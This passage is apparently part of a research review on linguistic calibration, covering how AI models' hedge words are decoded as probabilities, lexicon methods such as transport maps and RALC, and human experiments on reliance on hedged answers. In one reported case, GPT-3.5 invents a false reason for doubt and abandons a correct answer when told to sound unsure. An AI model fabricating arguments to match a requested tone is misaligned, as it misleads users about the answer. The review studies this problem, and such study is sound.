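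### A word's meaning as a Beta distribution

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, describe each phrase by a Beta distribution, the kind of curve used earlier for counts of agreeing samples. Its height at probability p, its mean μ and its variance are

$$f(p)\propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},\qquad \mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

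The sum α + β is the concentration, and a larger sum gives a narrower curve. For "maybe", Wang and colleagues suggest Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.22. "Exactly equal probability" also averages 0.5 but needs a much narrower curve, such as Beta(50, 50), with a standard deviation of 0.05.

They fit a curve to survey data by choosing α and β to match the mean and variance of the answers. In one of their surveys, 142 radiologists picked a preferred phrase for each of six levels of certainty. Seven picked "possibly" for probabilities of 0–5%, 25 for 10–25%, 24 for 25–75% and one for 75–90%. Treating each choice as the midpoint of its band gives a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.19, which corresponds to roughly Beta(1.4, 3.2).

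These choices show when radiologists would write "possibly", not what they would conclude from reading it, which also depends on what they already expect.

A Beta curve also can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1. For the phrase that listeners read as either 0.60 or 0.90, the matching curve is Beta(5.5, 1.8), which peaks at 0.84, a value no listener gave. The spread also mixes the range of probabilities one person gives a phrase with the differences between people.

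### Counting one answer in several bins

Ordinary ECE puts each answer in one confidence bin. If a phrase has a distribution, each answer can instead count partly in every bin the distribution covers. Let w be the probability that the phrase in answer n falls in bin m, s the average of the phrase's distribution within that bin, and y the correctness of the answer (1 or 0). Wang and colleagues then calculate

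$$\hat r_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}},\qquad \hat g_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_n w_{nm}},\qquad \mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_{nm}\right)\left|\hat r_m-\hat g_m\right|$$

Here r̂ is the share of answers in a bin that are correct, and ĝ is the bin's average confidence. If every phrase has a single value, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The table shows the result for a model that adds "maybe" to every answer and is right half the time.

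| Bin | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of each answer in the bin | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average confidence | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Share correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted gap | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Ordinary ECE would be zero here, but the generalised ECE is 0.17, or 0.19 with the 100 bins that Wang and colleagues use. This penalty makes sense if the spread reflects disagreement among listeners, because those who take "maybe" to mean 0.70 are overestimating the probability. Listener calibration therefore depends on choosing phrases that have the right average meaning and that people interpret similarly.

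In the table, however, the model looks underconfident in the low bins and overconfident in the high ones, even though its only word has exactly the right average. Any set of phrases with wide distributions will produce some of this pattern, so the measure needs careful interpretation.

### Swapping phrases with a transport map

Methods that correct numerical confidence can change 0.90 to 0.83, but a phrase like "maybe" can't be adjusted by a small amount. Wang and colleagues therefore correct a speaker by changing how often the speaker uses each phrase. They use optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

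Let a be the share of answers that use phrase k. The cost of replacing phrase k with phrase l is the resulting change in calibration error, divided by that share:

$$C_{kl}=\frac{1}{a_k}\Big(\mathrm{ECE}(k\to l)-\mathrm{ECE}\Big)$$

Suppose "likely" appears in 40% of answers, and replacing it with "maybe" throughout would lower the error from 0.12 to 0.10. The change in error relative to the share of answers moved is then −0.02/0.40 = −0.05. An algorithm uses this value for each pair of phrases to find the table of moves T with the largest estimated total reduction in error, where T gives the share of all answers that go from phrase k to phrase l. If it moves 12% of all answers from "likely" to "maybe", the advice is to change 0.12/0.40 = 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

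The map picks that 30% at random, so it can't separate the well-supported uses of "likely" from the weak ones. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues chose settings that discourage splitting a phrase this way, so that all uses of a phrase tend to be mapped to the same replacement. They also penalise large changes in how often each phrase occurs. Otherwise the map might turn every "present" in a radiology report into "maybe", which could improve calibration while making the report much less useful.

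### What the map recommends to radiologists

The radiology data consist of 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital, with the two scans at most 12 hours apart. Wang and colleagues treat the more detailed CT report as the truth. When the CT report is uncertain, they use the probability that its phrase refers to a likelihood above 50%.

Radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection. They were also underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident when they used words like "likely". The width of the distributions could explain part of this difference between words, as in the "maybe" example. It is harder for width to explain the differences between findings, since each phrase has the same distribution for every finding.

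For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the map's advice is to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely". For atelectasis, the paper's text has "may" replacing "absent", but a figure caption has it replacing "present". Only replacing "absent" would correct underconfidence. The swaps reduced calibration error and the Brier score on the half of the reports that Wang and colleagues held out for testing. No radiologist has tried to follow the advice, and it might be hard to use "likely" differently for each disease.

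### What it does for language models

Wang and colleagues also had models answer questions and pick one of twelve phrases to describe their confidence. The next table shows ordinary ECE before and after applying the map, with each phrase reduced to its mean.

| Model | Science exams (SciQ), before | After | TruthfulQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
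| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The map helped where models were badly calibrated and made little difference elsewhere. Standard numerical corrections did about as well, but they don't produce phrases.

The large gains on TruthfulQA are of limited use to a listener, because the corrected phrases conveyed about the right level of confidence overall but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. These models, all from 2024, answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and their Brier scores after correction were 0.21. A model that attached the same phrase to every answer, with a value equal to its overall accuracy, would score 0.22 or 0.23.

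The twelve phrases and their distributions came from GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues used phrases and distributions from a survey of 123 people instead, GPT-4o's generalised ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on SciQ and from 0.26 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that models do better with their own phrases and meanings. The survey's higher errors are probably more relevant to human listeners, who won't decode the words with GPT-4o's definitions.

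### Retrieving a phrase and rewriting the answer

A transport map swaps one phrase for another regardless of the sentence, whereas Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), the method of Yeh and colleagues, rewrites each answer separately. RALC needs a lexicon that gives each phrase a Beta distribution, and Yeh and colleagues built theirs without a survey. Language models proposed phrases from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and another model put each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B) then each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. Yeh and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to each phrase's scores, of which there were up to 180.

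RALC then handles each answer in four steps:

1. **Estimate the confidence.** In the most successful version, the model answers 20 times. If 18 samples agree, the estimate is Beta(18, 2).
2. **Correct the mean.** A curve fitted to questions with known answers maps the mean μ to a new mean μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b), where logit(μ) is the logarithm of the odds, σ is its inverse, and w and b are the fitted numbers. If answers with a mean of 0.90 are right 75% of the time, Beta(18, 2) becomes Beta(15, 5). The concentration stays at 20.
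3. **Retrieve phrases.** RALC takes the 30 phrases with the closest means and keeps the five whose whole distributions are closest.
4. **Rewrite.** A language model rewords the answer with the help of those five phrases.

The third step measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is exactly 0.75, a phrase that all raters read as 0.70 is 0.05 away. A phrase that half of them read as 0.60 and half as 0.90 is 0.15 away, even though its average is 0.75. When the target is narrow, phrases that raters agree about therefore tend to be closer to it.

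But the target's spread reflects how roughly the samples estimate the model's confidence, while the phrase's spread reflects how much raters differed on its meaning. If the model drew 80 samples instead of 20 and the same share agreed, the target would be narrower, and RALC would favor a phrase with more agreement among raters. There is no obvious reason to give listeners a more ambiguous phrase when the model has drawn fewer samples, because each listener knows only their own reading of the phrase and won't learn that the estimate is rough.

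### Faithfulness Divergence

Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single answers, Faithfulness Divergence (FD). It treats the distribution of readings as a belief and measures how much the belief changes when the truth comes out. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+y,\;\beta+1-y)\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\Big)$$

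The KL divergence compares the updated belief with the original one. Suppose a hedged answer about the museum has the readings Beta(3, 1) and turns out to be wrong. The updated belief is Beta(3, 2), and for whole numbers the divergence has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln 4-\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.303,\qquad \mathrm{FD}=4\times 0.303=1.21$$

The table compares this with Beta(15, 5), which has the same mean but much more agreement.

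| Readings | KL if wrong | FD if wrong | KL if right | FD if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.303 | 1.21 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Beta(15, 5) | 0.072 | 1.44 | 0.008 | 0.16 |

One observation changes a firm belief less than a weak one, so KL alone is lower for Beta(15, 5). Yeh and colleagues want a higher score for the firmer belief, because an error that everyone firmly believed should count as more surprising. They get this by multiplying KL by the concentration.

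They note that FD is not a proper scoring rule and shouldn't be a training target. The formula shows why. When readers agree closely on a value μ, FD approaches μ/(2(1 − μ)) for a wrong answer and (1 − μ)/(2μ) for a right one. If the answer is right with probability p, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FD}]\approx p\,\frac{1-\mu}{2\mu}+(1-p)\,\frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)},\qquad\text{lowest when } \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

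FD is highest for an answer with a 75% chance of being right when the conveyed value is 0.63, so it rewards too much hedging. Honestly conveying the true probability (μ = p) gives an average FD of 0.50 whatever p is, and conveying 50% for every answer gives the same average. If "maybe" is modeled as Beta(2, 2), FD is 0.44 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Results on three benchmarks

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five models from different families: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA. The table averages their results over the five models, with confidence estimated from agreement among samples. ECE is the generalised version, and AUC is again the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one.

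| Measure | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, original answers | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| ECE, prompt asking for hedges | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ECE, RALC | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| FD, original answers | 0.93 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| FD, RALC | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| AUC, original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUC, RALC | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

RALC roughly halved ECE, while asking for hedges barely changed it. A model that wrote "maybe" after every answer would have an FD of 0.44, better than RALC's in any of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the seemingly larger improvement in FD is weak evidence that the new wording is informative. (The paper's summary gives smaller reductions in FD, of 22%, 66% and 66%, than the 44%, 74% and 74% its results for each model imply.) AUC is better evidence, since constant hedging would leave it at 0.50. By that measure, RALC's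 hedges distinguish right from wrong answers only modestly.

The method depends on a good estimate of confidence. FD for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU was 0.58 when Yeh and colleagues estimated confidence from agreement among samples, 1.12 when they used ratings of the original wording, and 1.33 when they used token probabilities.

The lexicon seems to help with the wording. The confidence raters perceived in the rewritten answers had a rank correlation above 0.9 with RALC's target confidence. The correlation was markedly lower when the rewriting model received only the numbers α and β and chose its own words.

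### Whose disagreement the lexicon records

All these scores come from the same three models that rated the phrases for the lexicon, and no person read the rewritten answers. The scores show that RALC can choose words that those models decode as intended.

The rater models' prompt included example phrases from the dataset of Tao and colleagues, with the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. On that dataset's sentences, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's average ratings. This supports using the lexicon to rank phrases, but the test isn't fully independent because the prompt's examples came from the same dataset.

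The widths of the distributions have much weaker support. The 180 scores for a phrase vary because of differences among the 20 sentences and the three models, and because of randomness in each model's answers, not because of disagreement among people. The human examples probably understate disagreement too, because of Tao and colleagues' filter. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing those more than one standard deviation from the average shrinks the standard deviation to 54% of its original size. The raters' averages may also be too high for human readers, since Petridis and colleagues found an upward shift in other models.

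A narrow distribution in this lexicon therefore means that three small models rated the phrase consistently, but people may still disagree about its meaning. A survey like those of Wintle and colleagues could measure how well people agree on the few dozen phrases that a model uses most.

### Making the claim itself vaguer

A model can also avoid the spread of meanings in probability words by leaving them out and making a less specific claim that is more likely to be true. If it isn't sure the museum opened in 1908, it could say that the museum opened in the early 1900s. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) turns this into a method.

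One method samples 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the closest ones, so 1908 might be joined by 1907 and then 1905. Each time the set grows, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers in it and excludes the rest. The method then uses questions with known answers to set how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The statistical guarantee holds on average across similar questions, not for each question.

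In Jiang and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, the small Llama model was more accurate than GPT-4o because its answers were less specific. For example, "Kiev" was wrong as the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. The grading accepts any answer consistent with the truth, so "somebody wrote it" would count as correct for "Who wrote *The Great Gatsby*?" Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the claims were, and found that informativeness fell steadily as the claims covered more of the samples.

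Some vague claims are useless. In an example from Jiang and colleagues' earlier preprint, a model trained to rewrite claims first reduced a date of birth to the year 1994. When the required confidence was higher, it wrote that the person "was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

Vague claims need interpreting as well. When one annotator tried to identify which sampled answers each of 53 claims covered, 81% of the answers they picked were covered, and they found 91% of all the covered answers. For the designer, "in the early 1900s" may be ideal, since it can go on the poster without a phone call. But if the poster needs an exact year, "quite likely 1908" is more useful because it gives the designer a year to check.

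## Whether hedged answers improve people's judgments

A listener can decode a hedge correctly and still make a bad decision. The museum designer might read "quite likely" as 0.75, as intended, and print the poster even though phoning is cheaper on average. Experiments therefore need to distinguish the probability people decode, their reliance on the model (whether they go along with its answer), and the accuracy of their final decision. Band and colleagues tested decoded probabilities and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested reliance, both with models trained to hedge. Other researchers have added hedges by prompting a model or editing its answers, which shows the effect of the wording separately from any training.

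### Rewording explanations to match confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured decoded probability. In their main experiments, 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The questions covered all levels of model confidence about evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

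Of these participants, 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations that a model had written after being told to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". These phrases were unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that did reflect it, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" matched 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" matched anything higher.

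The table compares the models' own confidence with people's estimates. A lower ECE and a higher AUC are better.

| Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 71% |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 48% |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | all |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
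| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

With GPT-4o mini, people's estimates were better calibrated than the model's own confidence. The model was underconfident on these questions, and the rule mapped any confidence above 0.60 to "sure", which probably corrected some of the underconfidence.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, which closes a little over a third of each gap. With the best cut-offs, "somewhat sure" also covered a range only 10 or 20 points wide. Most of the benefit may therefore come from separating "sure" from "not sure", and the experiment provides little evidence about finer distinctions, such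 as between "likely" and "very likely".

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ before and after the collision, and then gave a different option as the correct answer. Some readers may have lowered their estimates because of bad arguments like this one rather than the hedge.

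### Longer explanations sound more certain

The reworded explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind was a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

People judged answers most likely to be correct after long explanations, less likely after short ones, and least likely after a single sentence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence, with moderate evidence of no real difference.

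If listeners take "somewhat sure" to mean more confidence in a long answer than in a short one, a lexicon that gives the phrase a single value will set it too low for long answers or too high for short ones. Fine-tuning a model on one-sentence trivia answers doesn't correct for this, and assistants often write long answers.

### Better estimates without better decisions

On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

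Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's final accuracy. They could tell better which answers were doubtful, but most didn't know enough to replace them. A hedge helps with a decision only if the listener can do something better than accept the answer, as the designer can by phoning the museum.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the AI's eight answers were right.

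Kim and colleagues showed answers to three groups of people. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges were assigned at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The study measured reliance and final accuracy, but people rated their confidence in the answers on a five-point scale rather than giving probabilities.

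| Result | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

In the no-AI column, "agreed" means that people happened to reach the same answer on their own.

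The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures, while the impersonal group differed on none. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better. But of these measures, only willingness to use the system differed significantly between the two hedged groups. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person hedge. The evidence for writing "I" is therefore weak. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment in support of first-person hedges, though it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

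People did infer different reasons for doubt from the two forms. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group and 7% of the impersonal group mentioned the system's own limits. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). A few people thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, and a listener who believes that has little reason to lower their estimate.

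### When a random hedge helps

Hedges placed at random made people more accurate. The AI was right only half the time, while people who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time, so anything that made people rely less on the AI was likely to help.

Kim and colleagues' exploratory results show how this depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy by 8.4 points, from 43.6% to 52.0%. If a share a of the AI's answers is right, hedging changes people's accuracy by

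$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a = 8.4 - 11.4a$$

percentage points, which is positive only when a is below 0.74. The same calculation for the impersonal hedge gives 0.57. These thresholds are rough, since they come from four right answers and four wrong ones, but they show why the hedges need to follow the model's confidence. Adding "I'm not sure" to answers that are right 90% of the time would have made these people slightly less accurate.

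A hedge can also prompt people to check the answer. In the first-person group, the share who said they had searched the web rose from 23% for plain answers to 34% for hedged ones. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a larger effect in a pilot study, where "I'm not sure" raised the rate of opening the cited source from 30% to 70%. The pilot had only six participants, so its estimate of the effect's size isn't reliable.

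### Plain answers count as confident ones

Most answers contain no hedge, so it matters how people treat a plain statement. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with a trivia game about obscure capital cities, which measured only whether people relied on an AI agent's answers. Twenty-five people saw just the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look it up later.

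People relied on about 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of certainty, and on about 90% of those with a plain opening such as "The answer is". When a response opened with a hedge, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time instead of relying on the model. If a model stops hedging its uncertain answers, those answers will therefore sound certain even without expressions of certainty.

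When answers used phrases between certainty and doubt, people varied widely in whether they relied on the answer or looked it up. In a lexicon with many grades of confidence, many of the phrases fall in this range.

### Why preference training discourages hedges

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of hedges to training on human preferences. In this training, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Among three versions of GPT-3, the original and the one fine-tuned on examples used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the one trained on preferences used fewer.

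A public reward model showed the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

The human choices used to train the reward model show a weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When people chose between a hedged response and a plain one, they picked the hedged one 9% less often. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so people didn't simply favour confident language.

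People may have rejected some hedged responses in the preference data because the answers were worse, rather than out of a dislike of hedging. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53% of the time, though the preference data may differ. Either way, a reward model that associates hedges with low scores will penalise appropriate hedges too, so preference training after a model has learned to hedge could undo some of that learning.

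### Words against percentages

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment to compare words with numbers. Each of 5,151 American users of generative AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Some screenshots included a label reading high or low confidence, some a figure of 85% or 30%, and some a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Others included only source icons or nothing extra.

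People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. These ratings are similar to decoded probabilities but can't be checked against them. The experiment didn't measure how much people relied on the answer or how accurate their final judgments were.

Ratings averaged 3.77 with high-confidence signals and 3.62 with low-confidence signals. The difference was about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is tiny for a drop in confidence from 85% to 30%. Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the difference depended on whether people saw words or percentages. People said they would trust the chatbot slightly more with words than with percentages, but more trust isn't an advantage when the answer is wrong.

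Wording had a much stronger effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because their participants saw all three levels of confidence over 40 questions and could compare them. Someone who sees a single label has to guess what the alternatives were. Warren and colleagues' participants could also judge some of the answers for themselves.

Interviews with eight other people suggest that people interpret percentages in different ways. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. With a number, listeners don't have to guess how probable "likely" is, but they may still need to know what the number measures.

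### Whether people notice miscalibration

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can notice and adjust when a model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, is wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The study measured how much people relied on the AI and how accurate their final answers were.

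| AI's average confidence | Took the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the AI's confidence scores, in either direction, removed about 40% of the AI's benefit. Few people noticed the error, and most thought the scores were appropriate. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of the people paired with the underconfident AI and 26% of those paired with the overconfident AI answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

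In a second experiment with 126 more people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was miscalibrated. They also showed them whether each practice answer was right and how well the AI had done overall. This time 74% to 76% identified the miscalibration, so about a quarter still missed it.

Knowing about the problem didn't significantly improve people's results. They could have subtracted 10 points from the overconfident AI's scores or added 10 to the underconfident AI's. Instead, they trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, even though it was as accurate as before. At least after a short practice session, few listeners seem to discount overstated confidence by the right amount, as model D's listeners do in the earlier table.

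### Whether listeners learn a model's usage

People can quickly learn a simple distinction between confident and hedged answers. In a second part of their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds and told them after each round how they had done. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. In one group, the agent expressed certainty only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. These players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

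A second group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, after which the agent was as reliable as in the first group. Players made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds. Ten of the 15 confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on all of them was still the best policy under this scoring, though Zhou and colleagues describe the players' behavior as overreliance. The same policy would be a mistake for the designer, who should print an answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.80.

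In the later rounds, players in this group made the right choice only 86% of the time, although the agent no longer made mistakes. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% for people who hadn't seen the errors. This difference explains only part of the shortfall, so they probably also rejected confident answers that were right. A third group, which saw five right answers with hedges, recovered fully and reached 98%.

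Early overconfidence therefore seems to do more lasting harm than early underconfidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) studies the same question using numerical confidence scores, and Zhou and colleagues describe its findings as similar. However, the groups in the trivia game were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants, which makes learning look easier than it is.

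Learning what a graded word means should take much longer. Suppose a listener expects "likely" claims to be right 80% of the time, but this model's are right only 70%. After n such claims with known outcomes, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3/n), so the 10-point difference is twice the standard error when n is 84. The listener would need 84 checked examples for "likely" alone, and users rarely find out whether each answer was right.

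People do adapt quickly to a partner's use of other kinds of words. In *Shades of confusion* (2021), pairs of people played a game in which they used words to refer to colours. They struggled at first with words that different people associate with different colours, but soon adjusted to each other. Both partners could see the colours, so they could notice a misunderstanding at once. But a "likely" claim that turns out to be false isn't evidence of a misunderstanding, since some likely claims should be false. The model is better placed to adapt than the listener, because listeners can be asked directly what "likely" means to them.

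## An average listener or each listener separately

A model can choose words like "likely" to match how the average listener interprets them, or it can keep a separate lexicon for each listener. Using the average is much simpler, but it corrects only part of the error in how listeners interpret the words.

### The error an average leaves in place

Suppose a model with confidence p in a claim uses the word w. Let m_i(w) be the probability that listener i decodes, and let m̄(w) be the average over N listeners. Each listener's error, m_i(w) − p, is the sum of m_i(w) − m̄(w) and m̄(w) − p. Squaring this sum and averaging over listeners gives

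$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m_i(w)-p\big)^2=\underbrace{\big(\bar m(w)-p\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m_i(w)-\bar m(w)\big)^2}_{\text{variance across listeners}}$$

The cross term disappears because the listeners' deviations from their own average sum to zero. A model can remove the bias by choosing a word whose average reading equals p, but matching the average doesn't reduce the variance in how listeners read that word.

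Suppose p is 0.75 and half the listeners decode "plausible" as 0.60 and half as 0.90, while half decode "good chance" as 0.68 and half as 0.74. (These readings are invented.)

| Word | Average reading | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plausible" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "good chance" | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Using a lexicon based on listeners' average interpretations would lead to choosing "plausible", although the typical error with "good chance" is a third as large. The two expressions' squared errors are equal only at a confidence of p = 1, so "good chance" is better at every confidence below that.

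Training has the same problem if the reward depends on an averaged reading. The next table gives the expected log score when the claim has a 75% chance of being right.

| Word | Score of the averaged reading | Average score of the real listeners |
|---|---|---|
| "plausible" | −0.562 | −0.633 |
| "good chance" | −0.566 | −0.568 |

The averaged reading makes "plausible" look slightly better, so a model trained on it would learn the worse word. Because the logarithm is concave, the score of an average reading is never lower than the average of the individual scores. A training program can avoid the mistake by scoring each simulated listener separately and then averaging the scores. The ensemble of 30 listeners in the image game described earlier averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. This was enough to discourage nonsense, but it would hide disagreement about hedges, as would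 a mapper that predicts people's average rating.

The choice of word also affects what people do. With the museum designer's threshold of 0.80, everyone phones after reading "good chance", but half print after reading "plausible".

### Words that suit a whole group

The simplest way to reduce disagreement about what uncertainty words mean is to use words that people already agree on. *Verbal uncertainty expressions*, a literature review, concludes that most people agree on the meaning of some phrases and that a small, carefully chosen vocabulary can make communication more precise. A developer could survey a few hundred people once and then, for each level of confidence, pick the word with the smallest squared bias plus variance. The model would not need any information about the individual reader.

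This method works best near the ends of the probability scale and at even chances, where people already agree on what phrases mean. Elsewhere on the scale, listeners' readings of even the most agreed-upon phrase may vary widely. A short vocabulary also forces the model to round its confidence. If the model is 0.75 confident and the nearest phrases have average readings of 0.60 and 0.85, rounding adds an error of at least 0.10.

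Evidence-based lexicons like the one Ho and colleagues built reduce the bias for a population, and a developer could make a separate one for each language or profession. The benefit depends on how far apart the groups' averages are. Suppose readings of "likely" have an overall standard deviation of 13 points, and two equally large groups average 70% and 76%. Giving each group its own lexicon reduces the variance by 3² = 9, from 169 to 160, which lowers the typical error from 13 points to 12.6. Separate lexicons are therefore worthwhile for languages whose translations differ a lot, but not for small differences between groups of English speakers.

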